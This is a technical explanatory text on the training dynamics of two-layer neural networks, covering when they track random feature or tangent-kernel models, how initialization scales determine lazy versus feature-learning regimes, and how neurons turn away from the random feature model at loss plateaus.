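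The order of learning follows from the geometry of high dimensions. Two independent random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine ρ of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d. Near ρ = 0, the closed formula for the expected ReLU kernel becomes

(1 + πρ/2 + ρ²/2 + …) / (2πd).

The first term is the same for every pair of inputs, so a model with that term alone could fit only a constant. The second term is proportional to the inner product of the inputs, which is the kernel of linear regression. At d = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the three terms in the bracket are 1, 0.157 and 0.005, so the kernel is nearly that of a linear model with an intercept.

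*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves this observation for a much wider class of inputs. It assumes that the input coordinates are independent up to a linear transformation, that inputs have a typical length of √d, and that the number of samples is at least of order d^(1+α) for a small constant α. The targets can take any bounded values. The paper compares gradient descent on a two-layer network with gradient descent on a simple model whose features are the input coordinates, a constant and a function of the input's length.

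When only the outer layer trains, the network is a random feature model, and the theorem shows that its output stays close to that of the simple model. For the ReLU, the required width is of order d^(2+α). The average squared difference between the two models' outputs is at most of order d to a negative power over a number of steps of order d log d divided by the learning rate. If the data vary by a similar amount in every direction, this is long enough for the simple model to come close to its best fit. Hu and colleagues prove very similar results for training the inner layer alone and both layers together.

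For the ReLU, the function of length is proportional to the length itself. In the standard setting, every input has length 1, so this function is constant and the simple model reduces to a linear function with an intercept. When lengths varied and the target depended partly on them, the full simple model followed a ReLU network much more closely than a version without the length terms.

The width condition does not involve the number of samples or a smallest eigenvalue, so the network can have far fewer neurons than training points. The better-known cases of the earlier theorems do not allow this. It is possible here because the proof follows only the few large eigenvalues that the simple model shares with the network's tangent kernel. The proof bounds the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the two kernel matrices. According to the paper, the cruder distance used in the all-time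 proof above would be too large to be useful.

Hu and colleagues scale their network so that the inner layer contributes as much as the outer layer to learning the linear part, which limits the comparison with the standard setting. Their result for training both layers therefore shows that the network tracks a linear model, but it does not show that the inner weights are effectively frozen. Only their result for training the outer layer alone describes the random feature model.

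The main experiment used 50-dimensional inputs, 20,000 training points and a network of 256 neurons, with the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, in place of the ReLU. Each target was the sign of the output of another network, which had five neurons. For the first 1,000 steps, the network and the linear model had indistinguishable training and test losses, and their outputs on individual test points agreed closely. The linear model then reached its best fit, while the network kept improving. Across input dimensions from 4 to 128, the discrepancy was smaller in higher dimensions, as the theory predicts.

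The pattern also appeared outside the conditions of the theorem. Hu and colleagues trained two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, each with four hidden layers, to tell cats from horses in 10,000 small photographs. Both networks matched the linear model's test loss for about 1,000 steps. Photographs do not have independent coordinates, so the early linear phase seems not to depend on the proof's exact assumptions.

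These loss curves resemble those of Ma and colleagues, in which the network diverges from the random feature model when that model's loss plateaus. The network diverges from the linear model earlier, and may continue to track its random feature model for a long time afterwards, because a ReLU random feature model can also learn quadratic and some higher-degree parts of the target, though more slowly. In the table above, the linear part of the error halves at t = 0.028 and the quadratic part at t = 0.50. Between those times, a linear model has little left to learn, while the random feature model is still improving with its features fixed.

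## How initial weight sizes and learning rates decide which model is tracked

The proofs that a network stays close to its random feature model require the outer weights to start small. If the outer weights start larger, the inner weights may still hardly move, but the network can end up computing a different function from the random feature model. This is because a wide network has so many inner weights that tiny changes to all of them can together change the output as much as changes to the outer weights do.

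In the example with one training point, d = 10, m = 1,000, the target is 1, and each of the 500 active neurons has feature value 0.316, as before. Each outer weight now starts at +β or −β, and every neuron has a twin with the same inner weights and the opposite outer weight, so the output still starts at zero. While the weights move only slightly, the error decays at the rate 50 + 500β², where the 50 comes from the outer weights and the 500β² from the inner weights. Each active b_k moves a distance of about β/(50 + 500β²), except when β = 0. In that case a_k has to grow before b_k can move, and the distance is the 0.00006 found earlier.

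| β | Error decay rate | Movement of each active b_k | Share of the output due to inner weights | Final output at an input perpendicular to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.00006 | under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| 0.032 | 50.5 | 0.0006 | 1% | 0.32 |
| 0.32 | 100 | 0.003 | 50% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 550 | 0.002 | 91% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 50,050 | 0.0002 | 99.9% | 0.0003 |

The last column uses the expected kernels, and the random feature model's output in that column is 0.32 in every row. The inner weight vectors have length 1 and none moves by more than 0.003, so the features look frozen throughout. The network and the random feature model agree at the training point, but at β = 0.32 the network's output at the perpendicular input is half the random feature model's. Adding neurons at fixed β would reduce the movement further but would not change the last column, so this difference would remain.

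### Random feature kernel or full tangent kernel

Each outer weight's gradient contains a feature value, so the outer-weight part of the tangent kernel grows with the square of the inner weights. The inner-weight part grows with the square of the outer weights. Suppose that the outer weights start with standard deviation β₁ and each coordinate of the inner weight vectors with standard deviation β₂. For two inputs of length 1 at angle φ, the expected contributions per neuron are

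outer-weight part: β₂² [(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / (2π)

inner-weight part: β₁² (π − φ) cos φ / (2π).

When the two inputs coincide, the inner-weight part is (β₁/β₂)² times the outer-weight part. In the standard setting, β₂ is effectively 1/√d, so this factor is dβ², which equals 1 in the middle row of the table.

When the inner weights barely move, the model that the network tracks depends on the ratio of the inner-weight part of the tangent kernel to the outer-weight part. If this ratio tends to zero as the width grows, only the outer-weight part is left and the network tracks the random feature model. If the ratio tends to a positive constant, the network tracks a linear model with the full tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). If the ratio grows without limit, nearly all the learning happens in the inner weights, and freezing the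 outer weights would make little difference. The term "random feature model" can mislead, because Chizat and colleagues also use it for the linear model with the tangent kernel, whose features are the gradients at the random starting weights and are also fixed.

Gradient descent also fits targets at different speeds under the two kernels. When β₁ = β₂ and the cosine ρ between two inputs is small, the outer-weight part is proportional to 1 + πρ/2 + ρ²/2 and the inner-weight part to πρ/2 + ρ², with the same constant of proportionality. Gradient descent with the full tangent kernel, which is the sum of both parts, therefore fits the constant part of a target at about the same speed as with the random feature model, the linear part twice as fast and the quadratic part three times as fast.

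With β = 1/√m, the ratio is d/m. For d = 100, that is 1% with 10,000 neurons and 50% with 200. This common choice of β therefore makes the inner-weight part negligible only when the network is much wider than its input dimension.

### A phase diagram for starting sizes

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, worked out which starting sizes keep the inner weights nearly still as the width goes to infinity with the training set fixed. Their network is

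f(x) = (1/α) Σ_k a_k σ(b_k·x),

with Gaussian starting weights of sizes β₁ and β₂ as above. The quantities α, β₁ and β₂ may all depend on m. Dividing every weight by its starting size and changing the unit of time leaves only two combinations that matter:

κ = β₁β₂/α and κ′ = β₁/β₂.

κ is the typical contribution of one neuron to the output, and κ′ is the size of the outer weights relative to the inner ones. The limits of κ and κ′ don't always distinguish different kinds of training. With weights of order 1, α = √m and α = m both give κ → 0 and κ′ = 1, but the two networks train very differently. Luo and colleagues therefore use the exponents γ and γ′ as coordinates, where κ ≈ m^(−γ) and κ′ ≈ m^(−γ′). A larger γ means each neuron contributes less, and a larger γ′ means the outer weights are smaller relative to the inner ones.

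They then measure how far all the inner weights together move during training, relative to their starting length. As width increases, this relative movement tends to zero in the linear regime, stays of order 1 in the critical regime, and grows without limit in the condensed regime, where the neurons that contribute most gather around a few directions.

A short calculation gives the boundary. Suppose that the inner weights stay where they are, so that each feature has size about β₂. If m neurons with outer weights of size a all push the output the same way, they produce about maβ₂/α. To fit a target of size 1, the outer weights must supply about

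a = α/(mβ₂).

If the outer weights start far above α/(mβ₂), a slight adjustment of either layer is enough. This is the case when mκ is large, or γ < 1. Otherwise the outer weights have to grow to α/(mβ₂), and the inner weights stay nearly still only if this value is far below β₂. That requires mβ₂²/α to be large, or γ′ > γ − 1. Either condition is sufficient, so the boundary is γ = 1 for γ′ ≤ 0 and γ′ = γ − 1 for γ′ > 0.

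An exactly solvable model gives both halves of the boundary above. *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) studies a very wide two-layer network with several outputs and σ(z) = z in place of the ReLU. It takes α = cm for a constant c, and the strongest component of its target has size θ. In its solution, training hardly changes the hidden features if cθ is far below β₂√(2β₂² + β₁²). This threshold is about β₂², up to a factor of √2, when the outer weights start much smaller than the inner ones, and about β₁β₂ when they start much larger.

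If the features change, the relative size of the two layers' initial weights also affects how much each layer learns. Nakamuta and Teramae find that the inner layer can do most of the learning for some target components, but only if the outer weights start much larger than the inner ones. Both layers help learn other components, including the strongest when c is large enough. Their simulations of finite-width nonlinear networks showed the same contrast between changing and unchanging features.

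### What the two theorems prove

Luo and colleagues prove that whenever γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, with high probability, the relative movement of the inner weights tends to zero and the training loss falls exponentially. Like the all-time proof of E and colleagues, their proof requires the expected Gram matrices of both layers to have positive smallest eigenvalues. When γ ≤ ½, the starting output would not vanish with width, so they use the twin-neuron arrangement to cancel it. The outer weights may still change by a large factor, and when γ ≥ 1 in the linear regime, they may have to grow far beyond their starting size.

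On the other side of the boundary, where γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, the relative movement tends to infinity. This theorem assumes that training succeeds: at least one target is ½ or more, and at some time the loss falls to 1/(32n). No residual can then exceed ¼, so the output at that training point must be at least ¼. The conservation law for each neuron gives |a_k| ≤ ‖b_k‖ + |a_k(0)|. If the inner weights had stayed near their starting size, the output could therefore be at most of order

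m(β₂² + β₁β₂)/α = mκ/κ′ + mκ.

Both terms go to zero in this region as the width increases, so the inner weights must have grown enormously. Luo and colleagues base their proof on a similar inequality for each neuron.

Their experiments used four training points in one dimension and networks of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 neurons. For each pair of exponents, they fitted a power of m to the relative movement at the end of training. The fitted power was negative in the linear regime and positive in the condensed regime, and crossed zero near the predicted boundary. When they changed α, β₁ and β₂ but kept γ and γ′ the same, the fitted power hardly changed.

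The learned functions also differed. With 1,000 neurons and γ′ = 0, the curve through the four points was jagged at γ = ½, smooth at γ = 1 and close to straight segments at larger γ. In runs with up to a million neurons, neurons gathered more tightly around a few directions as width increased in the condensed regime, while on the boundary the tightness stayed about the same. The evidence for this gathering comes from a single tiny dataset, while the theorems on movement cover general data.

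The diagram classifies families of networks as m grows, so a single network of fixed width has no γ or γ′. This matters for the runs of Ma and colleagues with 200 neurons and unlimited data, where the network moved away from the random feature model even though its outer weights started at zero. Starting them at zero keeps a wide enough network close to that model when the training set is fixed. The guarantee does not apply with unlimited data, because no finite width is large compared with the sample.

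### Common starting sizes, and two meanings of "Xavier"

The table shows where several initialization schemes that are standard in practice or in theory fall in the diagram, with d fixed. It includes constants such as √2 where a scheme specifies them.

| Recipe | α | Outer size β₁ | Inner size β₂ | γ | γ′ | Limit at large width, fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1 | √(1/m) | √(1/d) | ½ | ½ | Random feature model |
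| He | 1 | √(2/m) | √(2/d) | ½ | ½ | Random feature model |
| Outer size β = m^(−s), s > 0 | 1 | m^(−s) | order 1 | s | s | Random feature model |
| Tangent-kernel scaling | √m | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | Full tangent kernel |
| Xavier | 1 | √(2/(m+1)) | √(2/(m+d)) | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |
| Mean-field scaling | m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |

E and colleagues studied the family in the third row. It lies in the linear regime for every s, although their bound on the difference between the two functions tends to zero only for s > 1/6. Luo and colleagues bound how far the weights move, which is a weaker conclusion than a bound on that difference.

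The name "Xavier" is used for different initial weight sizes. Ma and colleagues call their starting weights "Xavier-type". Their inner weights have size 1/√d, and they give 1/√m as the original Xavier size for the outer weights, although they start the outer weights at zero in most of their runs. Luo and colleagues call this combination of 1/√d and 1/√m LeCun initialization. The true Xavier recipe sets the size of each layer's weights from its number of inputs plus its number of outputs, so widening the network shrinks the inner weights as well as the outer ones. When m is much larger than d, both layers have weights of size about √(2/m).

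At m = 200 and d = 100, inner weight vectors have typical length 1 under the "Xavier-type" initialization of Ma and colleagues and 0.82 under true Xavier initialization. Raising m to 10,000 leaves the first length at 1 but shrinks the second to 0.14, so results for "Xavier-type" weights do not carry over to very wide networks with true Xavier weights.

Even smaller starting weights lead to the condensed regime. In *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Chen, Luo and Wang (2024) analyse the case where both layers start at size m^(−s) with s > ½ (γ = 2s and γ′ = 0), for smooth activations resembling the hyperbolic tangent. The loss stays flat at first, then drops, then reaches a much longer plateau.

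The initial flat stretch lasts until the weights grow large enough to produce a non-negligible output. Until then, each a_k grows in proportion to the useful component of b_k, and that component grows in proportion to a_k, so both grow roughly as e^t in the units used by Chen and colleagues. The output of m neurons is then about m(m^(−s)e^t)², which reaches 1 at t = (s − ½) ln m. Chen and colleagues prove that, to leading order, the first drop ends at this time, which is about 4.6 for s = 1 and 10,000 neurons. A random feature model instead plateaus when its outer weights have fit the target as well as its fixed features allow.

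### Mean-field scaling

With α = m and weights of order 1, fitting a target of size 1 requires outer weights of order m/m = 1, the same order as the inner weights. Both layers' gradients carry the same factor 1/m, so the layers move at similar speeds, and there is no early period in which the outer layer fits the target while the inner weights stay nearly fixed.

Ma and colleagues tested the mean-field scaling with 200 neurons, 100-dimensional inputs and unlimited data, using a single ReLU neuron as the target and a step size of 0.001. Almost all the neurons moved significantly and contributed to the final function, whereas under the conventional scaling only a few did. In runs with finite samples, the test error of the mean-field networks changed smoothly with width and hardly worsened even when the network was highly over-parameterised. They judge the mean-field scaling more stable than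 the conventional one, though not always better.

Dividing the weights of both layers by √m absorbs the factor 1/m and turns the gradient equations into the conventional ones with time divided by m. Mean-field training is therefore ordinary training from outer and inner weights of size 1/√m, which is why it shares its place in the diagram with true Xavier weights. Conversely, a conventional start with outer weights of 1/√m and inner weight vectors of length 1 corresponds to mean-field outer weights of order 1 and inner vectors of length √m, and moving a vector that long by a distance of order 1 barely changes its direction.

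Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, plotted the paths of individual neurons in 512 dimensions, with a target made of two ReLU neurons. From a mean-field start, the neurons moved away from their starting points and lined up with the target's neurons. When the factor in front of the sum over neurons was √m times larger, they stayed close to their starting points. Both networks reached a training loss below 0.001.

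### Why large starting weights make training lazy

Chizat and colleagues found that when they increased the starting size of all the weights in a two-layer ReLU network, training hardly changed the weights, even though an inner weight vector moves at a speed proportional to its outer weight. In this regime, which they call lazy training, the model behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights.

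In the table for one training point, the inner weights move farthest at β = 0.32, where the outer weights match the feature values. When the outer weights are small, the inner weights move too slowly to get as far. For large β, the inner weights start moving at a speed proportional to β, but the error decays at a rate proportional to β², which leaves them less time to move, so the distance they cover shrinks as 1/β.

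A network can be lazy in this sense without being well approximated by the random feature model. At β = 10 the inner weights barely move, yet they account for 99.9% of the learning. Chizat and colleagues enlarged both layers by the same factor, which leaves β₁/β₂ unchanged, so their networks approached a linear model in which both layers contribute.

For the squared loss, their criterion for lazy training is that

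(distance from the starting output to the target) × (curvature of the model) / (slope of the model)²

is much less than 1. Slope and curvature here describe how the output depends on the weights. Multiplying the model by a constant c multiplies both by c, so the whole expression falls as 1/c, provided that the starting output stays bounded. The twin-neuron arrangement guarantees this by making it zero. For a two-layer network with a factor 1/α in front, the expression is on average at most of order 1/√m + α/m. It vanishes with width for α = √m but not for α = m, in agreement with the phase diagram.

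"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" reports experiments in which lazy training hurt performance. The first trained a network of 50 neurons on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with a target made of three ReLU neurons. The test loss rose with the size of the initial weights, then levelled off at the loss of the linear approximation. Another experiment, also with 100-dimensional inputs, varied the network's width m. The test error grew with width when the output was scaled by 1/√m, but stayed close to zero when it was scaled by 1/m.

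The gap was also large in image classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a widened convolutional network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when forced into the lazy regime. An earlier method using random features had reached 84.2%, so linearity alone does not explain the poor result. The linearised network's training problem was also badly conditioned, meaning some parts of the error shrank extremely slowly.

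A narrow network can also train lazily. For smooth models that start at zero output, Chizat and colleagues prove that a large enough scale makes gradient flow converge to a local minimum near the start, even if the model has too few weights to fit the target. When the outer weights instead start near zero, any error left at the random feature model's best fit can still turn the inner weights. At the best fit of the full linear approximation, however, the slope of the loss is nearly zero in every weight, so a lazy network can stay at a plateau that a network with small outer weights would leave. In Chizat and colleagues' runs with 50 ReLU neurons in 100 dimensions, large starting weights led to a high population loss and small ones to a low loss. With intermediate starting weights, the loss was still falling slowly when training stopped.

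### When the data grow with the network

The phase diagram describes training on a fixed dataset as the width grows. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, instead let the number of samples grow in proportion to the number of inner weights, md. The inputs are Gaussian, and the targets depend on one hidden direction, plus noise. The network's output is scaled by 1/m, and its inner weight vectors stay at length 1. Montanari and Urbani compare initial outer weights of order √m with those of order 1.

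A network with a factor 1/m in its output and initial outer weights of order √m starts from the same function as a conventional network without that factor and with outer weights of order 1/√m, but the two train very differently. The ratio of the inner-weight part of the kernel to the outer-weight part is m² times larger in the network with the factor 1/m. Its outer weights stay nearly constant for a long time while its inner weights learn, which is the opposite of a random feature model, where only the outer weights are trained.

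| Outer weights start at | Time of order 1/m | Time of order 1 | Time of order m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order √m | Inner vectors move by about 1/√m and the network learns roughly the best linear fit | Inner vectors move by order 1, but not towards the hidden direction; training error falls and test error does not | If the network has not yet fitted the noise, its outer weights grow until it does |
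| Order 1 | Little changes | Both layers change by order 1; the network learns the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together | Outer weights grow to order √m; training error approaches zero while test error rises |

In the upper row, the inner vectors eventually move by order 1, even though for fixed d the starting weights have γ = ½ and γ′ = −½, well inside the linear regime. This is consistent with the phase diagram because the data are different. With a fixed training set, each neuron's share of the fitting shrinks as neurons are added. Here every added neuron comes with a proportional number of new noisy points, so its share stays the same.

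In the lower row, the network loses the learned feature as test error rises late in training. The component of the inner vectors along the hidden direction falls to about 1/√m, an effect Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The best time to stop training is after the network has learned the direction and before the outer weights grow. For a fixed ratio of samples to weights, larger networks start to overfit later.

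These stages come from applying a statistical physics method to a Gaussian approximation of the network. Simulations of actual networks trained by stochastic gradient descent agreed well with the predictions. The rigorous results cover shorter times. For the order-1 start, they show that the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below m^(1/4), and that the mean-field equations remain accurate up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3).

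### One large step

Most of the theory so far uses gradient flow, in which the inner weights slow down as the error falls. But a finite step of gradient descent can move these weights far before the error has changed.

Ba and colleagues isolated this effect. They kept the outer weights at their small random starting values, took one gradient step on the inner weights, and then refitted the outer weights on fresh data by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The numbers of samples, input dimensions and neurons grew in proportion. The inputs were Gaussian, and the target was a function of one hidden direction.

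In this limit, ridge regression with either the untrained features or the tangent kernel cannot beat the best linear function of the input. A small step, which moves each inner vector of length about 1 by about 1/√m, makes the features better than the random ones, but they still cannot beat the best linear function. Ba and colleagues prove this for odd activation functions. The improvement over the random features disappears as the network becomes very wide compared with the input dimension.

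A step √m times larger moves each vector by order 1 and can overcome this limit. The first gradient moves nearly all the neurons along the same line, whose direction is the average of y_i x_i over the training points and is correlated with the hidden direction. The outer weight a_k determines how far and which way neuron k moves along this line. After a small step, the vectors are still nearly perpendicular to one another, and in ridge regression their features behave like linear functions of the input plus noise. After a large step, each neuron computes a clearly nonlinear function of the hidden coordinate z, roughly σ(κ_k z + noise), where κ_k depends on a_k.

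If the target and the activation are both the error function, neurons with κ_k = √3 reproduce the target exactly once the noise averages out. Ridge regression then has error at most of order d/n, so with enough samples per dimension its error is lower than that of any linear function of the input. Ba and colleagues prove a similar advantage when the target and the activation are both the hyperbolic tangent. Simulations in 512 dimensions matched the predicted difference between small and large steps.

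The advantage depends on the combination of target and activation. The proof requires a bounded activation, which excludes the ReLU, and a target that such averages can approximate well. For other combinations, Ba and colleagues expect that learning good features takes more than one step, even when the target depends on only one direction.

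## How large outer coefficients end the agreement

In this section the outer weights start at zero, as in most runs of Ma and colleagues. Each outer weight multiplies the gradient on its neuron's inner weights, so while the outer weights are small, the inner weights barely change and the network stays close to its random feature model. But fitting the finer parts of a target with fixed features requires large outer weights, and a network that tracks the random feature model develops them too. A large outer weight changes the direction of its neuron's inner weight vector, so the neuron's feature no longer matches the one in the random feature model.

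### Where large coefficients come from

Let H be the m by m matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the average of σ(b_j(0)·x)σ(b_k(0)·x) over the data. Let h be the vector whose k-th entry is the average of the target times feature k. The random feature model then obeys

dã/dt = h − Hã.

This linear system splits into independent parts. Take an eigenvector v of H with length 1 and eigenvalue μ. Write q = v·h for the overlap of the target with this direction, and c = v·ã for the model's coefficient along it. Then dc/dt = q − μc, and starting from zero,

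c(t) = (q/μ)(1 − exp(−μt)).

For finite data, this is the earlier singular-value solution with μ = s²/n. H and mG have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a coefficient converges at the same rate as the matching part of the error decays.

A coefficient starts growing at speed q, whatever its eigenvalue μ, and levels off near q/μ after a time of order 1/μ. With μ = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the coefficient is about 0.49 at t = 5 and 6.3 at t = 100, and its limit is 10. Weak directions (small μ) can therefore end with very large coefficients, but only after a long time.

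The combined feature Σ_k v_k σ(b_k(0)·x) has mean square μ, so the individual features nearly cancel when μ is small. Adding an output of typical size w requires a coefficient of w/√μ along the direction v, so this cancellation makes the coefficient large. The table compares three targets, each lying along a single direction.

| Eigenvalue μ | Overlap q | Coefficient at t = 5 | Coefficient at t = 100 | Final coefficient | Total reduction in loss |
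|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 6.3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.005 |

In the last row, the model takes tens of thousands of units of time to reach a coefficient of 10, which removes a loss of only 0.005.

When two neurons have nearly parallel inner weights, the difference of their features is a weak direction. In 10 dimensions, with inner weight vectors 10 degrees apart and inputs uniform on the sphere, the sum of the two features has eigenvalue 0.099 and their difference has eigenvalue 0.00073. If the part of the target along the difference has a typical size of 0.1, the model ends with outer weights of about +2.6 and −2.6 on the two neurons. Their large contributions almost cancel, leaving the small correction needed to fit the target.

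If the target's mean square is at most 1, the vector of outer weights can grow to a length of at most 0.64√t by time t, because the ratio (1 − exp(−μt))/√μ is at most 0.64√t for every μ. At t = 100 the limit is 6.4, which the middle row of the table nearly reaches.

In their study of slow deterioration, Ma and colleagues use a slightly looser version of this bound to show that the size of the random feature model's output also grows no faster than √t. They trained models of many widths on 500 points, and after the initial fall in test error, almost all the curves stayed below a fixed multiple of √t. They attribute the eventual rise in test error to the large weights gradient descent builds along weak directions as it removes the last of the training error.

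Neuron k's outer weight is the sum of the coefficients along all the eigenvectors, each multiplied by the k-th entry of its eigenvector. A coefficient of 10 gives each neuron an outer weight of size 1 when it is spread evenly over 100 neurons, and about 7 when it is spread evenly over two.

### Why neurons turn at the plateau

Suppose that a network has followed its random feature model all the way to the plateau, where the residual is orthogonal to every feature. Then, as before, b_k·g_k = 0 for every neuron, where g_k is the residual-weighted average of the inputs on which neuron k is active. The inner weights move at velocity −a_k g_k, which is perpendicular to b_k, so b_k turns without changing length. Its angular speed is

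|a_k| ‖g_k‖ / ‖b_k‖.

Given the same g_k and the same length, a neuron with ten times the outer weight turns ten times as fast.

The effect on the loss grows with the square of the outer weights. Under gradient flow, the loss of the full network changes at the rate

dL/dt = −Σ_k (b_k·g_k)² − Σ_k a_k² ‖g_k‖².

The first sum comes from the outer weights and the second from the inner weights. Early in training, the second sum is tiny because every a_k is near zero. As the random feature model approaches its plateau, the first sum goes to zero, but the second need not. If it doesn't, the network's loss keeps falling after the random feature model's loss levels off.

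This formula also explains why the two loss curves should separate near saturation. The first sum is shrinking, so the curves can separate once the second sum is comparable to it, even if the outer weights are small and do not suddenly grow. An outer weight of 0.1 may have no visible effect while the outer layer is still learning quickly, yet account for nearly all the progress once that layer has stopped learning.

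Turning the inner weight vectors can also make a weak direction stronger. The two neurons 10 degrees apart are active on nearly the same inputs, so they have almost the same g_k. Their outer weights have opposite signs, so they turn in opposite directions. At the plateau, both inner weight vectors and the gap between them are perpendicular to this common g_k, so moving the vectors apart along g_k widens the gap. The two features then cancel less, and the eigenvalue of their difference rises. The random feature model can only increase the outer weights on this pair, but the network can change the features so that smaller outer weights would be enough.

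For some residuals, no neurons turn. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, a ReLU network without offsets is a linear function plus an even function, one that takes the same value at x and −x. Suppose that x and −x are equally likely, and that the residual changes sign with x but has no correlation with any linear function. Then g_k = 0 for every direction of b_k, and the error is permanent, even with large outer weights. A network can leave the plateau by this route only if turning neurons can reduce some of the remaining error.

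### Large coefficients need a remaining error

E and colleagues bound a neuron's displacement by the product of its outer weight and the error, summed over time, so the neuron can turn far only if that product stays large enough for long enough.

Weak directions provide both. Along a direction where the target has size w, the error is w exp(−μt) while the coefficient is (w/√μ)(1 − exp(−μt)). With μ = 0.01 and w = 1, at t = 69 the coefficient has reached 5 and half the error remains. Integrating the product over all time gives

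w²/(2μ^(3/2)).

The integral equals 0.5 for μ = 1 and 500 for μ = 0.01. Even if the weak direction spreads over 100 neurons, each neuron's share of the bound is about 50, which no longer guarantees that its inner weights barely move. The integral is only an upper bound on movement, because the norm of g_k can be much smaller than the error, but it shows why the argument for frozen features fails first along weak directions.

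Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, studied two-layer networks that first fit their training data with nearly random features and only much later generalise to new data. An experiment there with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, comes close to testing the role of the residual, the error that remains on the training data. Without weight decay, if the random features can fit all the training data, the gradient reaching the hidden layer shrinks to zero with the residual. Weight decay prevents an exact fit, so a small residual remains and keeps producing a gradient in the hidden layer.

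Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 71, using 2,016 training examples, and averaged the results over 15 random seeds. Around epoch 100, the gradient reaching the hidden layer was larger with a weight decay of 0.0002 than with none. The outer weights made their large changes first, then the hidden weights did, and then the network generalised. Without weight decay, this late generalisation did not occur. This is better evidence than a correlation because Tian changed one setting and compared the outcomes. But weight decay also acts on the weights directly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the residual.

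### Why the departure speeds up

As a neuron turns towards a direction that reduces the error, its feature becomes more useful. Gradient descent then increases the neuron's outer weight, which makes it turn faster.

A single feature and a single target neuron show both the acceleration and its end. Let both inner weight vectors have length 1, with an angle φ between them, and let the inputs be uniform on the sphere in 10 dimensions. For a feature frozen at angle φ, the best outer weight is

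a = [(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / π,

and the sideways pull ‖g_k‖ at that plateau is (π − φ) sin φ/(20π). The table gives the turning speed at the moment when the feature is released.

| Angle to the target neuron | Best outer weight | Share of starting loss left | Sideways pull | Turning speed, radians per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 0.11 | 99% | 0.014 | 0.0016 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 90% | 0.025 | 0.0080 |
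| 60° | 0.61 | 63% | 0.029 | 0.0176 |
| 30° | 0.88 | 22% | 0.021 | 0.0184 |
| 10° | 0.99 | 3% | 0.008 | 0.0081 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Between 120 and 60 degrees, the pull only doubles, but the turning speed increases elevenfold, mostly because the outer weight grows. The outer weight is largest near the target direction, but the neuron slows there because little error remains.

In a network with many neurons, most have small outer weights at the plateau, and the feedback then matters more. Let one neuron have outer weight a₀ at the plateau, and hold the other neurons fixed. Write θ for the small angle through which it has turned, κ for the mean square of its feature and γ for the sideways pull. To first order in θ,

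da/dt = κ(a₀ − a) + γθ

dθ/dt = γa.

The second equation describes how the neuron turns, and the term γθ in the first makes its outer weight grow as the feature improves. In 10 dimensions κ is 0.05, and the table suggests a pull of 0.025. If a₀ = 0.01 and the outer weight never changed, the neuron would need 2,000 units of time to turn by half a radian. With the feedback it needs about 310, and its outer weight rises to about 0.22 in that time. An otherwise identical neuron that reaches the plateau with a₀ = 0.1 needs about 120, so a tenfold larger outer weight cuts the time to about 40%. The next section covers the exact time scales for a case where the outer layer is fast.

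The equations also show that the plateau is unstable for a neuron whose outer weight is exactly zero. The gradient with respect to its inner weights is zero, but any slight turn towards lower error, or any small outer weight, grows exponentially, at a rate of about 0.01 per unit of time in this example. This growth occurs because the loss curves downward in a direction that combines turning the neuron with increasing its outer weight.

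Downward curvature has a similar role in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026). Montanari and Wang keep the number of neurons fixed while the sample size and input dimension grow in proportion, and they use targets that depend on a few hidden directions. After a first phase of training, the gradient becomes small and training mainly follows the directions in which the loss curves downward. Whether the network learns the hidden directions depends on a threshold in the ratio of samples to dimensions, which corresponds to an abrupt change in the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix after the first phase. The result supports this account of leaving a plateau, but it does not establish whether a random feature model reaches the same plateau, because they do not compare the network with one.

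Neurons also compete, because their updates all depend on the same residual. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) proposes that neurons that start better aligned with the target receive larger updates and align further. As these neurons improve the fit, they shrink the residual, which makes the updates to the other neurons smaller.

Göring and colleagues trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons, with added noise and weight decay, on targets that depend on a few of the input coordinates. A theory in which the neurons are independent draws from one shared distribution predicted roughly when feature learning would begin, but badly underestimated how much the test error would then improve. When they extended the theory so that the typical weight size could adapt separately for each input coordinate, its predictions matched the measured learning curves.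 This supports the idea that small initial advantages grow, but only indirectly, because the theory describes the distribution of weights at the end of noisy training and not how individual neurons change during training.

### The two experiments up to the separation

The 200-neuron run described at the start is Ma and colleagues' single-neuron experiment, in which the target was one ReLU neuron pointing along the first coordinate, σ(x₁). The two loss curves separated around the time the random feature model's loss saturated. Ma and colleagues report the same behaviour from other random starting weights, though the number of neurons that went on to grow varied.

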